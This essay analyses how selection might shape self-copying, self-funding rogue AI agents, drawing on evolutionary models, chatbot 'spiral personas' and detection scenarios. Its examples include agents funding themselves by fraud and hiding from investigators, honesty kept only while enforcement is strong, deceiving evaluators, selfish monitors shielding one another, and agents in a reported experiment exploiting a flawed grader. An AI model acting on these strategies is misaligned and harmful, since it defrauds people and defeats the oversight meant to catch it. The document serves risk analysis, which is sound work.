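An agent with years of good reviews on a freelance site would risk more, because it would be expensive to replace. If one crime could expose a lineage of 50 copies, the possible loss would be $100,000. The same invoice would then be worth sending only if it raised the risk of that loss by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The premise that crime is unprofitable is therefore more plausible for established agents, and for copies that investigators can easily link to one another, than for new and isolated ones. Even then, selection might favour agents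 that are honest most of the time and commit crimes when the risk is low.

### When the victim is not the host

The most serious problem with the argument is that doing harm may not get an agent removed, because its fraud victims don't supply its compute. The agent pays a cloud company for its server, and that company may never learn of the fraud. If the company does close the account, the agent can rent from another. The early death of the host, which limits virulence in the trade-off model, may therefore have no equivalent for rogue agents.

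The link is closer when an agent depends on one victim for a long time. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* imagines a man who helps pay the bills of a woman he met online and has never seen. The paper implies that she is an agent. The agent would do better if he kept his job and didn't become suspicious. It might take less each month than a fraudster who wants everything at once, though it could take more over several years.

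An agent that harms other victims can still lose its money or the ability to spend it. A victim who paid by card can dispute the charge. The bank then recovers the money from the company that handled the payment, which can take it out of the agent's account and close the account. Cryptocurrency transfers are harder to reverse, but many are public. An exchange, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, may refuse coins that it can trace to a reported fraud, and the issuers of some dollar-linked coins can freeze them. In either case, the agent would be unable to spend the coins on servers.

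Reversed payments reduce a fraudulent agent's earnings even if nobody finds its server. If they cut its surplus from $1,500 to $800, honesty does better than fraud once the removal rate for fraudsters exceeds 32%, rather than 67%.

The police can also get a court to order a cloud company to shut down the server and hand over its records. Those records might lead to other copies that paid from the same wallet, so the crime could endanger the lineage as well as the copy that committed it.

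All of this depends on someone noticing the loss, reporting it and knowing enough for others to trace it. Selection would therefore probably be much stronger against an agent that steals $5,000 from one person than against one that takes 50 cents from each of 10,000 people. Some harms, such as higher compute prices or a flood of unwanted messages to volunteers, have no obvious victim to report them. Removal also takes time. With a surplus of $1,500 and no removals, one fraudster becomes more than five in three months, so shutting down only the original at that point would leave at least four.

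Harm to the seller of compute is different, because the seller can see the unpaid bill and directly switch off the machine. The argument that selection favors less harmful agents is therefore most convincing as a prediction that surviving agents will pay their cloud companies on time and cause them no trouble, which they could do while robbing other people.

Agents can also avoid removal by hiding. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel expects selection to favour escaped AIs that use few resources and copy themselves slowly so that nobody investigates. This would spare their hosts some harm, but selection would favour such restraint only to the extent that using more resources or copying faster would attract attention.

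The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more pessimistic. They warn that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that help the systems escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their April 2026 paper.

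The growth formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the removal rate is 70% for ordinary fraudsters, but other fraudsters spend $100 a month disguising their payments, which cuts their rate to 50%. Their surplus falls to $1,400 and their lineage grows by 20% a month. Honest agents outgrow the ordinary fraudsters, but the fraudsters who disguise their payments outgrow both. Whether they can do this for $100 a month depends on what defenders can observe.

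### A test case in chatbot personas

Raymond Douglas's *persona parasitology* applies the same biology to "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopted in long conversations, often with mystical talk and spiral imagery. Chatbots in these personas encouraged users to post text that could bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Adele Lopez found the phenomenon mostly in OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an update to the model's memory.

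Douglas regards the pattern of text that spreads as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. A persona might sincerely wish its user well while the pattern that produces it spreads in ways that damage people. How much damage selection allows should depend on what the pattern requires from the user to spread.

| How the pattern spreads | What it needs from the user | Harm that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
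| A long private relationship | To keep coming back for weeks or months | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Posts that recruit other people | To stay well enough to post and persuade | Higher |
| Text that ends up in training data | To upload it once | Highest |
| Messages from one AI to another | Nothing | Uncertain, with no selection against harming people |

A self-funded agent copies itself by renting a server, so it doesn't need users in order to spread. In that respect it resembles the case in the last row of the table, although it still needs people's money. An agent has reason to avoid harming a client if it depends on that client for regular income, but not if it makes its money by sending out a million false invoices.

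In early 2026, Douglas predicted that the personas would split within about a year into distinct strains, each suited to one way of spreading. Traits that helped them spread, such as wanting to continue existing and campaigning for AI rights, would persist, while decorative ones like the spirals would tend to change. Douglas also expected subtler personas to appear within months if AI companies tried to suppress the existing ones and, with less confidence, that many cases would be mild and some severe, with few in between. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

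The post also lists reasons the predictions might fail. Patterns of text can mix more freely than genes. Models can reason about what would work, so they may adapt faster than selection alone would allow. Companies replace models every few months, which could wipe out whole lineages. People also control the training and the platforms.

The commenter who separated evolutionary from economic parasitism objects that these systems do not evolve by Darwinian selection. Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions or earn rewards, and copying the finished weights introduces no errors for selection to act on. Another reply suggests a middle ground similar to human culture. Cooks could think about what they were doing, but people improved their ways of preparing food over many generations without knowing why the better ones worked. This middle ground seems to describe a self-funded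 lineage best, since agents would plan their changes but customers, competitors and defenders would determine which changes lasted.

The little evidence available goes against the predictions. A commenter reports that new cases largely stopped appearing once GPT-4o was gone. If this is right, the personas did not spread to other models, let alone split into specialised strains. The commenter concludes that training GPT-4o to please users had produced the behaviour, and that the messages between AIs were mostly decoration. The drop in new cases could also be an example of a lineage dying with its host, a possibility Douglas had listed. Douglas had also warned that strains might take longer to separate if few people were affected, so the failure doesn't rule out selection in a larger population.

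Self-funded agents might survive the loss of a model more easily because they could pay for another. One reader of the post expects the pressure towards parasitism to increase substantially once many such agents exist, since developers couldn't simply train the tendency out of the next version. This argument applies best to agents that have their own copy of the model's weights.

### Natural selection, breeding and planning

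Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to make AI more selfish. By selfish he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. His main concern is competition between companies and between militaries, which could produce this selection without rogue agents. In one example, a company uses two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so embedded in daily operations that removing it would be disruptive. The second is more likely to survive. A rogue agent could also lower its chance of being removed by making its removal disruptive, rather than by doing less harm.

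Hendrycks bases his argument on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet has produced many meek and obedient animals. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. Using Godfrey-Smith's scale from marginal to paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. Developers choose which AI systems to release and try to weed out disobedient ones, so even fierce competition need not make the systems selfish. They add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill.

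Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. But they doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers bred cattle for traits like milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which may help it deceive them.

Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far better than any human at chess without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence because they can only choose moves. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had much more freedom to act, and they escaped their restrictions without any evolved desire to escape.

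In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that developers of complex systems can test only outward behaviour, so rare but catastrophic failures may go unnoticed. They also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

The two sides disagree much less about rogue agents than about AI in general. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money could be gravely dangerous. Boudry thinks somebody will probably release such systems eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the rogue ones.

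If a lineage of self-funded agents lives by fraud, each successful lie helps pay for the next copy. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that language models lack this feedback. Their future spread doesn't depend on whether their apparent deception works, so he concludes that it serves no interest of their own. This is reasonable for a chatbot answering a question, but it does not carry over to agents that fund themselves by fraud.

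He also observes that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal. Survival of the host population is a low standard for safety, since even myxoma didn't wipe out Australia's rabbits. The decline in lethality depends on conditions that rogue agents may not share.

If agents direct their own evolution, their goals matter more. An agent whose goal is to run an honest business could turn down a profitable fraud and edit its copies to do the same. One whose only goal is money might work out the best fraud in an afternoon instead of through hundreds of generations of trial and error. Change that is less Darwinian can therefore be either more or less harmful. Selection also continues, because if ten agents deliberately choose ten different policies, the policies that bring in more money per agent lost will still become more common.

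Rogue agents may do less harm because they would start from models that developers had trained to be helpful and law-abiding. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs are still much friendlier to people than wolves are, because people bred their ancestors. A rogue agent's good behaviour might last longer than a feral animal's if the agent keeps calling one of these models, since the training affects every call.

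### Selected and strategic harmlessness

Rogue agents might be harmless because the harmful ones have not survived (selected harmlessness), or because each has worked out that crime is currently unprofitable (strategic harmlessness). Agents of both kinds could behave identically for years, then behave differently when conditions changed.

Suppose that 1% of agents are fraudsters and the rest are honest by disposition. The share of fraudsters removed each month then drops from 70% to 40%, perhaps because the police have less money. In the earlier example, the fraudulent lineage would now grow by 35% a month and the honest one by 8%. Fraudsters would take nearly 21 months to reach half of the population, which would give people time to notice and respond. If the other 99% had been honest only for strategic reasons, they could all turn to fraud on the day they learned of the change.

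When enforcement varies, selection can favour strategic agents, which commit fraud only when enforcement is weak. Suppose the removal rate for fraud alternates monthly between 70% and 40%. Over two months, agents that are always honest grow by 17%, agents that always commit fraud by 42%, and strategic agents by 46%. Strategic agents do less harm than constant fraudsters, but their honesty in the months of strong enforcement doesn't show that they would stay honest if enforcement collapsed.

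Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish AI which understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives, but they object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection will make obedient AI selfish. However, a self-funded agent doesn't need to have become selfish through selection to be strategically harmless. An instruction to make as much money as possible already gives it a reason to behave well while it is easy to shut down, and to stop behaving well when it isn't.

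Catching agents with bad intentions wouldn't remove the problem entirely. One reply to Douglas suggests that if people become good at detecting malice, selection will favour agents that mean well but happen to behave in ways that help them spread. For example, an agent might sell a worthless investment that it sincerely believes in, and so pass any test of its honesty.

Hendrycks expects cooperation based on mutual benefit to last only as long as people have something to offer. He notes that people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. bturtel similarly thinks that an early escape would be relatively mild, because AI would still need people to build and run its hardware, and that an escape would be worst once AI no longer needed them.

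Self-funded agents still need people for chips, electricity and nearly all their income, so by this reasoning they have a strong incentive not to ruin humanity as a whole, but much less incentive to spare any particular person. An agent could also become strong enough to stop behaving well long before it could do without people. Once a lineage can replace its copies faster than others remove them, it can tolerate losing a few to the police.

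## When selection would favour agents that benefit humans

Removing harmful agents could at best leave a population of harmless ones. Mutualists would spread only if agents that give up resources to help people left more copies than agents that keep everything for themselves. Hendrycks expects the reverse, because selfish species typically have an advantage over altruistic ones. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an exception, a model in which an AI lineage can benefit from helping people much as a household benefits from buying insurance.

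### Why usefulness alone is not enough

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people and would therefore treat them kindly. Self-funded agents do depend on people to buy their work and make their chips, so a richer human world could support more agents. But it would support every lineage of agents, including those that had done nothing to make it richer.

Suppose two lineages of equal size each grow by 10% a month. One starts spending 5% of its output on maintaining free software that businesses rely on. The businesses prosper and hire more agents from both lineages, which raises each lineage's monthly growth to 20% before the cost of the maintenance. After that cost, the helpful lineage grows by 14%, which is faster than before but slower than the other's 20%. After two years it has fallen from half of all agents to less than a quarter. A larger shared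 benefit would not have prevented this, because it would have sped up both lineages equally.

People could lose the benefits of AI even if every AI cared about them to some degree. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers several such AIs, each of which would rather another AI gave up the resources to help. If AIs that keep more resources also grow faster, one AI that cares too little is enough to reduce what people receive until they are no better off than before AI existed.

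### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao model AI instances, each a fixed amount of compute that can run one copy of a standard model. Instances that share an inherited policy form a lineage, typically a family of models. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts from three months to a year. In each cycle, an instance either uses a fraction $c$ of its resources to provide a service to people or uses all of them to make copies. Lo and Zhao call an instance aligned if it provides the service and self-directed if it doesn't, whatever its goals.

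In each cycle, a shock hits the whole lineage at once with probability $p$. The shock could be a fault in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. People may then restore some of the instances. They support an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they target aligned instances, from no better than chance at $s = 1/2$ to perfect at $s = 1$.

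Support adds $h_H$ offspring to an instance after a shock. In a normal cycle it adds a reward, equal to a fraction $B$ of the instance's usual output $m$. The lineage can also restore itself without people, which gives every instance $h_A$ offspring after a shock. The average number of offspring per instance is then:

| | After a shock | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | $s h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 - c + sB)$ |
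| Self-directed | $(1-s)h_H + h_A$ | $m(1 + (1-s)B)$ |

A lineage can mix the two behaviours. Let $f$ be the share of its instances that help in each cycle, and let $G_{\text{shock}}$ and $G_{\text{normal}}$ be the factors by which the lineage grows in the two conditions. Because growth compounds, selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

$$I(f) = p\log G_{\text{shock}}(f) + (1-p)\log G_{\text{normal}}(f)$$

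Suppose shocks come in 2% of cycles, helping reduces an instance's offspring by 5%, targeting is perfect, and the lineage can't restore itself. In normal cycles, people give no rewards and a self-directed instance has 1.1 offspring. After a shock, each instance that people restore has one offspring.

| Share that helps | Growth in a normal cycle | Left after a shock | Long-run growth per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
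| 0 | 10% | Nothing | The lineage dies at the first shock |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% | 4.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.8% | 40% | **5.7%** |
| 1 | 4.5% | 100% | 4.4% |

The purely self-directed lineage does best in 98 cycles out of 100 and has the most offspring on average, but the first shock destroys it. The lineage in which every agent helps people is safe, but it gives up more growth than it needs to for that protection. A lineage in which only some agents help gives up a little growth in ordinary times, and people rebuild a good part of it after a shock.

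### How much help selection favours

Lo and Zhao's main theorem gives the share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest, for any $h_H$ above zero. It is convenient to write $r = 2s - 1$, the difference between an aligned and a self-directed instance's chances of support. With random support, $r$ is zero and selection favours no help at all. If $rB \geq c$, selection favours helping all the time. In between, when $r$ is positive but $rB$ is less than $c$, the favoured share is

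$$f^* = \underbrace{p\,\frac{1+(1-s)B}{c-rB}}_{\text{hedge}} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{r}}_{\text{leakage}} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}}_{\text{substitution}}$$

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The hedge is the value of helping as insurance against shocks. It rises when shocks are more common or helping takes fewer resources. Leakage is the protection self-directed instances still get because people support some of them by mistake. Substitution is the protection the lineage can provide for itself.

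The condition $rB \geq c$ looks like Hamilton's rule in biology, according to which selection favours helping a relative if the relative's benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's cost. Here $r$ measures targeting instead of relatedness. Unlike the relatedness of two sisters, which is fixed, targeting depends on people's judgement and could collapse within a year if they stopped checking whom they were supporting.

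Without rewards, $B$ is zero and the hedge is $p/c$. The table continues the example with a 2% chance of a shock and a 5% cost of helping.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration relative to human restoration | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
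| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0 |

If people target correctly 90% of the time, selection stops favouring help once the lineage's own capacity to restore itself exceeds about 23% of what people provide. Perfect accuracy raises that limit only to 41%. Below about 78% accuracy, selection favours no help even from a lineage that can't restore itself at all.

Small regular rewards raise the favoured share far more than better rescue does, because rewards arrive in almost every cycle while rescue matters only in the occasional disaster. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 3% of normal output raises the share from 0.28 to 0.65, and one of about 4% raises it to 1.

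### Customers and savings

Lo and Zhao did not design their model for self-funding rogue agents, so applying it to them is an inference. A customer's payment is the closest thing such an agent has to a targeted reward. Suppose an agent makes $2,000 a month and could check its work properly for another $100. If 90% of careful agents and 10% of careless ones earn a bonus, checking covers its cost once the bonus reaches $125, since $0.8 \times 125 = 100$.

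This incentive doesn't depend on the agent being vulnerable. When $rB \geq c$, the favoured share is 1 however well the lineage can restore itself, so a rich lineage that no longer needed rescue would still have a reason to keep its customers happy.

But customers pay for what benefits them, even when it harms others. A shop that hires an agent to write fake reviews will pay more for convincing ones, and the shoppers who believe them have no say in the payment. The agent's targeting accuracy is high towards the shop but no better than chance towards the shoppers, or worse if the most misleading reviews earn the most. Agents can also get money by harming the people who hand it over, as in fraud. Competition for customers could therefore produce agents that serve whoever pays them and have no reason to avoid harming anyone else.

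The cost of helping must also include the income that an honest agent turns down. In the earlier growth comparison, 100 honest agents became 110 in a month and 100 fraudulent ones became 175, before any were shut down. The honest lineage therefore ended the month with 37% fewer agents. If shocks came in 2% of months, selective rescue could support honest behaviour at most 5% of the time. Shutting down fraudsters makes it easier for rescue to favour honest agents. If others shut down 60 of the fraudsters and two of the honest agents that month, 115 fraudulent and 108 honest agents remain. The honest lineage then has only 6% fewer agents, and the ceiling rises from 5% to 33%.

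It is unclear, though, who would restore a rogue agent. A company restores its models after a failure because it owns them, but a rogue agent has no owner, and its clients can hire another agent if it vanishes. If human restoration is close to zero, even modest savings exceed 23% of it, and the hedge is worth nothing.

Money makes self-restoration especially convenient, because an agent with cash can rent a new server within minutes. Lo and Zhao analyse a lineage that can either help people or invest in its own recovery. It switches completely from helping to investing once each unit of investment yields more than $r h_H/c$ units of recovery. That threshold is 16 in the example with 90% accuracy.

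Ordinary saving could plausibly pass it. Shocks arrive every 50 cycles on average, so a lineage of constant size that saves 1% of its income each cycle will have about half a cycle's income in reserve after an average wait, a return of roughly 50 to one. It would then do best to save about 1.8% of its income and spend nothing on helping, instead of spending about 1.4% on helping as it did before. Copies that join a growing lineage would dilute the reserve, and an exchange or a token issuer might freeze it. The risk of a freeze gives a rogue agent a reason to hold its money where nobody can freeze it, rather than a reason to help humans.

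### How the incentive to help erodes

A lineage can also lose its dependence on people just by growing, even if the agents' technology and people's judgement stay the same. Suppose that people can restore a fixed number of instances after a shock, and that a lineage of 1,000 has a capacity to restore itself equal to 5% of the human capacity, measured per instance. At 90% targeting accuracy, selection favours a helpful share of 0.22. If the lineage grows to 4,000, the human help available per instance falls to a quarter, so the ratio rises to 20% and the favoured share drops to 0.03. The favoured share reaches zero somewhere above 4,500 instances.

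If the lineage can keep growing without people, its agents stop helping them permanently. If it can't, shocks repeatedly cut its numbers and make human help valuable again, so the agents can return to helping people. Spreading human help across many agents also matters less when one repair can serve them all, as a software patch can.

People may also stop targeting their support. Checking which agents deserve it takes effort, and if everyone benefits when agents behave well, people who skip the checking do better than those who check. In the running example, with no self-restoration, selection favours some help only if more than 55% of people target perfectly while the rest give support at random. If those who check are right nine times in ten, the threshold rises to 69%. Lo and Zhao find that targeting can sustain itself above a critical level, provided the people who target keep enough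 of the benefit. Below that level, agents help less, so checking becomes less worthwhile and more people stop doing it.

This suggests that customers of self-funded agents will keep doing checks that benefit themselves, but not checks that mainly benefit others. Nearly all the benefit of testing a bug fix before paying goes to the customer, who gets a working program, whereas investigating whether the same agent sends false invoices to strangers mostly protects the strangers. Lo and Zhao model the decline of targeting as natural selection over human generations, but customers could stop investigating much sooner than that because it is a nuisance.

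Penalties could replace rewards, but Lo and Zhao show that harsher ones don't always work better. In one example, helping reduces an instance's offspring by 10%, faking help for the evaluators by 15%, and replicating outside human control by 20%, and evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Selection favours genuine help only if the penalty for apparent self-direction is between about 12% and 56%. Selfishness does better under a weaker penalty, and faking does better under a stronger one because the penalty also falls on helpful instances that evaluators misjudge.

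Selection also stops favouring helpful agents when the controls end. If support becomes random and helping costs 5% per cycle, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish agents falls to about 8% of its former value within 50 cycles, ignoring shocks. Mutualists in nature can also abandon a partnership when its conditions change.

Mohseni derives how strong sanctions must be to stop selfish AIs from spreading. Suppose well-behaved AIs leave 10% of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing. Selfish variants spread unless the chance of catching one, multiplied by the share of its resources it loses when caught, is at least 10%. If monitors catch half of them, each one caught must lose at least a fifth of its resources.

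If people delegate the monitoring to AIs from the same population, the outcome depends on how common selfish variants are at the start, because selfish monitors don't report other selfish variants. With a 50% chance of detection at first and a 50% loss, selfish variants die out if they start below 60% of the population and take over if they start above it.

### Help that is too little for human survival

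Even if selection keeps some helpful behaviour, there may be too little of it. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster, that self-directed activity slows its growth, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how strong they can become, people survive in the long run only if the helpful share exceeds

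$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

where $\beta_+$ is the benefit of helpful activity and $\beta_-$ the harm of self-directed activity. If the two are equally strong, the required share is one half, more than the 0.40 that selection favours even with perfect targeting in the running example. If the benefit is twice the harm, the required share is one third. A share of 0.40 is then enough, but the 0.28 that results from 90% accuracy isn't. For the human population to die out in the model, AI must also be able to outgrow it without human support.

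Complete dependence protects people in a different way. If AI can't restore itself at all and a smaller human population is less able to restore it, AI becomes more vulnerable to shocks as the population shrinks. It then does less damage, and the human population can recover. People may still fare badly for a long time, but in the model, AI cannot drive their numbers to zero.

With some self-restoration, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from the same starting point. In 52% of them, people became numerous enough within ten human generations to make AI help them sufficiently. In one such run, five shocks in the first human generation held AI back while human restoration capacity grew. A run in which people died out had only one shock in that generation.

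These results concern an AI population large enough to affect humanity's growth, not a few thousand agents selling reports and writing emails. Human success in them also means population size, so a growing human population would count as success even if it included many people who had lost their savings to fraud.

### How far to trust the result

Nobody has measured the parameters, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative. With no rewards and no self-restoration, the favoured share exceeded the required share in 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% of normal output raised this to 36.4%. Simultaneously making shocks more common, targeting better, help cheaper and the required share lower raised it to 99.7% without any reward. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities of human survival, but they show that rescue alone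 supports enough help only when several conditions are favourable together.

The insurance argument depends on instances of a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all do the same thing in a given cycle, selection favours either constant helping or constant selfishness. In the running example, with 90% accuracy and no self-restoration, the favoured share of helping then falls from 0.28 to zero, and selection favours helping only above about 92.5% accuracy. Copies of a self-funded agent that share their instructions and call the same commercial model might well act alike, so this less favourable case is the more relevant one.

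Selection may also be too slow to matter. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of what happens after human control ends, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to approach the favoured share. Even if self-funded agents completed a cycle every month, 600 cycles would take 50 years. Agents that can work out which behaviour is profitable would change theirs long before then.

The most doubtful assumption is that targeting accuracy stays fixed while agents evolve. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their successors while people decide how much compute each gets. If an AI can get more compute by deceiving its evaluators than its ability alone would bring, evolution favours both ability and deception. People's judgement, even if 90% accurate at first, would then get worse. Harris suggests tying reproduction to objective tests instead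 of human impressions. That is feasible for a bug fix, which either works or doesn't, but much harder for an agent's claim that it has harmed nobody.

Programs far simpler than today's agents, with no ability to reason or plan, have evolved to evade a test. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) describes work by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on self-copying programs that mutate and compete for processor time. Ofria wanted to eliminate mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, so he moved each mutant into a separate test environment and measured its speed. Mutants soon evolved that recognised the test environment and paused copying while in it. When he varied the environment at random to stop this, mutants evolved that copied quickly only some of the time.

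### Shared reproduction and bargaining power

Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg proposed a different route to mutual dependence in 2025. They asked whether people and AI could become parts of a single evolutionary individual, as two ancient microbes did when they formed the first complex cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes how people could supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the hub for information. Selection would then act on the combination, so neither part could gain by ruining the other.

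*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) suggests how humans and AI could come to reproduce together. When people had children, the children's devices would receive copies of the parents' AI algorithms. An AI that harmed its family's chances of reproducing would then reduce its own chances of being copied, much as a parasite passed only from parent to offspring limits its own spread by harming its host.

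A self-funded lineage has no such tie, because it can copy itself whenever it can afford a server. Rainey and Hochberg have "nonreplicating" AI in mind, according to the introduction reproduced in Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) expects the interests of AI lineages that do replicate to diverge from people's unless they are kept aligned by something like policing, sanctions or choice of partners, all of which involve targeting.

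A merger would not necessarily be good for the people in it, either. One of the two ancient microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell's energy. It has lost most of its genes, and the nucleus controls it. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position. He also imagines businesses that store their routines in AI systems, copy them to new sites and recruit new staff there. Such businesses might keep the people who comply best with the AI's decisions. A self-funded agent that hired people through a platform like RentaHuman could begin to work this way without anyone planning a merger.

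Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (2026) is more hopeful. In his simulations, people and AI reach a stable, mutually beneficial state under moderate governance, while too little or too much governance can lead to domination or hold back development. But he builds the exchange of benefits into the model. He doesn't ask whether an AI that took benefits without giving any back would outgrow the rest, which is the problem Lo and Zhao start from.

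Mohseni bases most of his argument on bargaining rather than evolution. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most what their cooperation is worth to it, and that value falls to zero as the AI learns to do without them. Even while the AI still needs people, suppliers will undercut one another if it can buy the same thing from several of them, until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. So if a self-funded agent can choose among many cloud companies, no single company has much power over how it behaves, even though the agent needs a server.

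An AI that neither needs people nor cares about them might leave them alone, which would make it a commensal. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI didn't want anything they had. He doubts this would hold for an AI whose goals have no natural limit, since it could outbid people for land, energy and materials without attacking anyone. Agents that pay for their own compute could do the same on a smaller scale by driving up its price.

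## How paying for compute changes detection

An agent that pays its bills gives the seller of compute little reason to investigate it. But it has to open accounts and send payments, which create records that stealing compute would not. Whether paying makes a rogue agent harder to find depends on who looks at those records and what they are trying to find out.

### Five questions for an investigator

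Someone who suspects that a rogue agent is active has five things to find out:

1. Is something running that nobody has accounted for?
2. Is it an AI agent?
3. Does any human control it?
4. Which copies belong together?
5. Can anyone stop it?

Suppose the owner of a small web forum notices that a new member has posted 300 messages overnight. The speed suggests software, but a simple script could post as fast as an AI agent, so the forum owner has to check whether the messages respond sensibly to what other people wrote. Even sensible messages wouldn't show whether a human controls the agent, because an agent with an attentive owner could post exactly the same things as one whose owner died last year. The best evidence of human control would be that the person named on the agent's server account can pause it on request.

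The forum's owner can ban the member, but only the cloud company can switch off the server. Even then, copies on other servers would keep running. To find those copies, investigators need something that connects them, such as a shared wallet.

Renting compute produces more evidence than stealing it, but the evidence is split among several companies, and possibly nobody has a reason to combine it. A cloud company knows who opened the account, how they paid and how much computing they used, but it generally doesn't read what its customers' programs write. A company that sells model calls receives the text of every call, so it is much better placed to tell an agent from a script and to see what instructions the agent is following. Payment companies may know where the money came from.

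### What theft, fraud and honest work leave behind

| | Thief | Fraud-funded renter | Honest renter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has reason to complain | The owner of the machines | The fraud victims | Perhaps competitors |
| Records | Security alerts, unexplained use, a higher bill | Account, payment and usage records, victims' reports | Account, payment and usage records, invoices, reviews |
| What a report would probably describe | A break-in | A scam | A cheap and reliable freelancer |
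| Who might oppose its removal | Nobody | Few people | Its customers |

A company whose compute is stolen has a reason to investigate, logs to examine, and the power to switch the machines off. If an agent instead pays for compute with money from fraud, the victims have a reason to investigate but can't see the logs or switch off the machines. A victim may know only an email address and a wallet address, and has to persuade a bank or the police to approach companies that have more information. Because humans commit fraud all the time, the police could investigate the case thoroughly without ever asking whether the culprit was an AI.

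Complaints also achieve nothing if nobody reads them. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 maths problems and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and over the next 27 minutes the group used it to "solve" all 34 remaining problems. About a quarter of the agents objected, some by filing formal reports with the organisers. But nobody was monitoring the reports as they came in, and the objectors couldn't remove the false solutions themselves.

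An honest agent's customers have nothing to complain about. They may know that they are dealing with an AI, as Pip's customers on iLands did, but they have little reason to ask whether a human controls it. If a cloud company closed the agent's account, they would lose a supplier they liked and might ask the company to reconsider. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers. GPT-4o was an ordinary commercial product, but the episode shows how attached people can become to a system they find useful or pleasant.

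A mutualist could therefore be easy to detect but hard to remove. A commensal would be harder to notice because it would have no victims or admirers, but few people would object if someone shut it down.

### How long discovery might take

Suppose investigators have a 50% chance each month of discovering a thief, a 25% chance of discovering a fraud-funded renter and a 5% chance of discovering an honest one. These figures are invented. "Discovery" here means establishing that an AI agent is running and that no human controls it. If the chance $p$ stays the same every month, the mean time to discovery is

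$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} t\,p\,(1-p)^{t-1} = \frac{1}{p}$$

| Agent | Monthly chance of discovery | Mean time to discovery | Still undiscovered after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 0.5 | 2 months | 0.02% |
| Fraud-funded renter | 0.25 | 4 months | 3% |
| Honest renter | 0.05 | 20 months | 54% |

The difference also distorts what people learn from the agents they discover. Suppose one agent of each kind starts up every month. In the long run, investigators will discover an average of one of each kind a month, so two-thirds of the agents they know about will be criminals. But at any time there will be about two thieves, four fraudsters and 20 honest renters still undiscovered, so more than three-quarters of the hidden agents will be honest. Someone who judged rogue agents by the known cases would think them much more harmful than they were. (The calculation doesn't show that a large hidden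 population exists, since it assumes that honest rogue agents start up as often as the others.)

Copying makes a lineage easier to discover. If an honest lineage has ten copies and each has an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that investigators discover at least one in a given month is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

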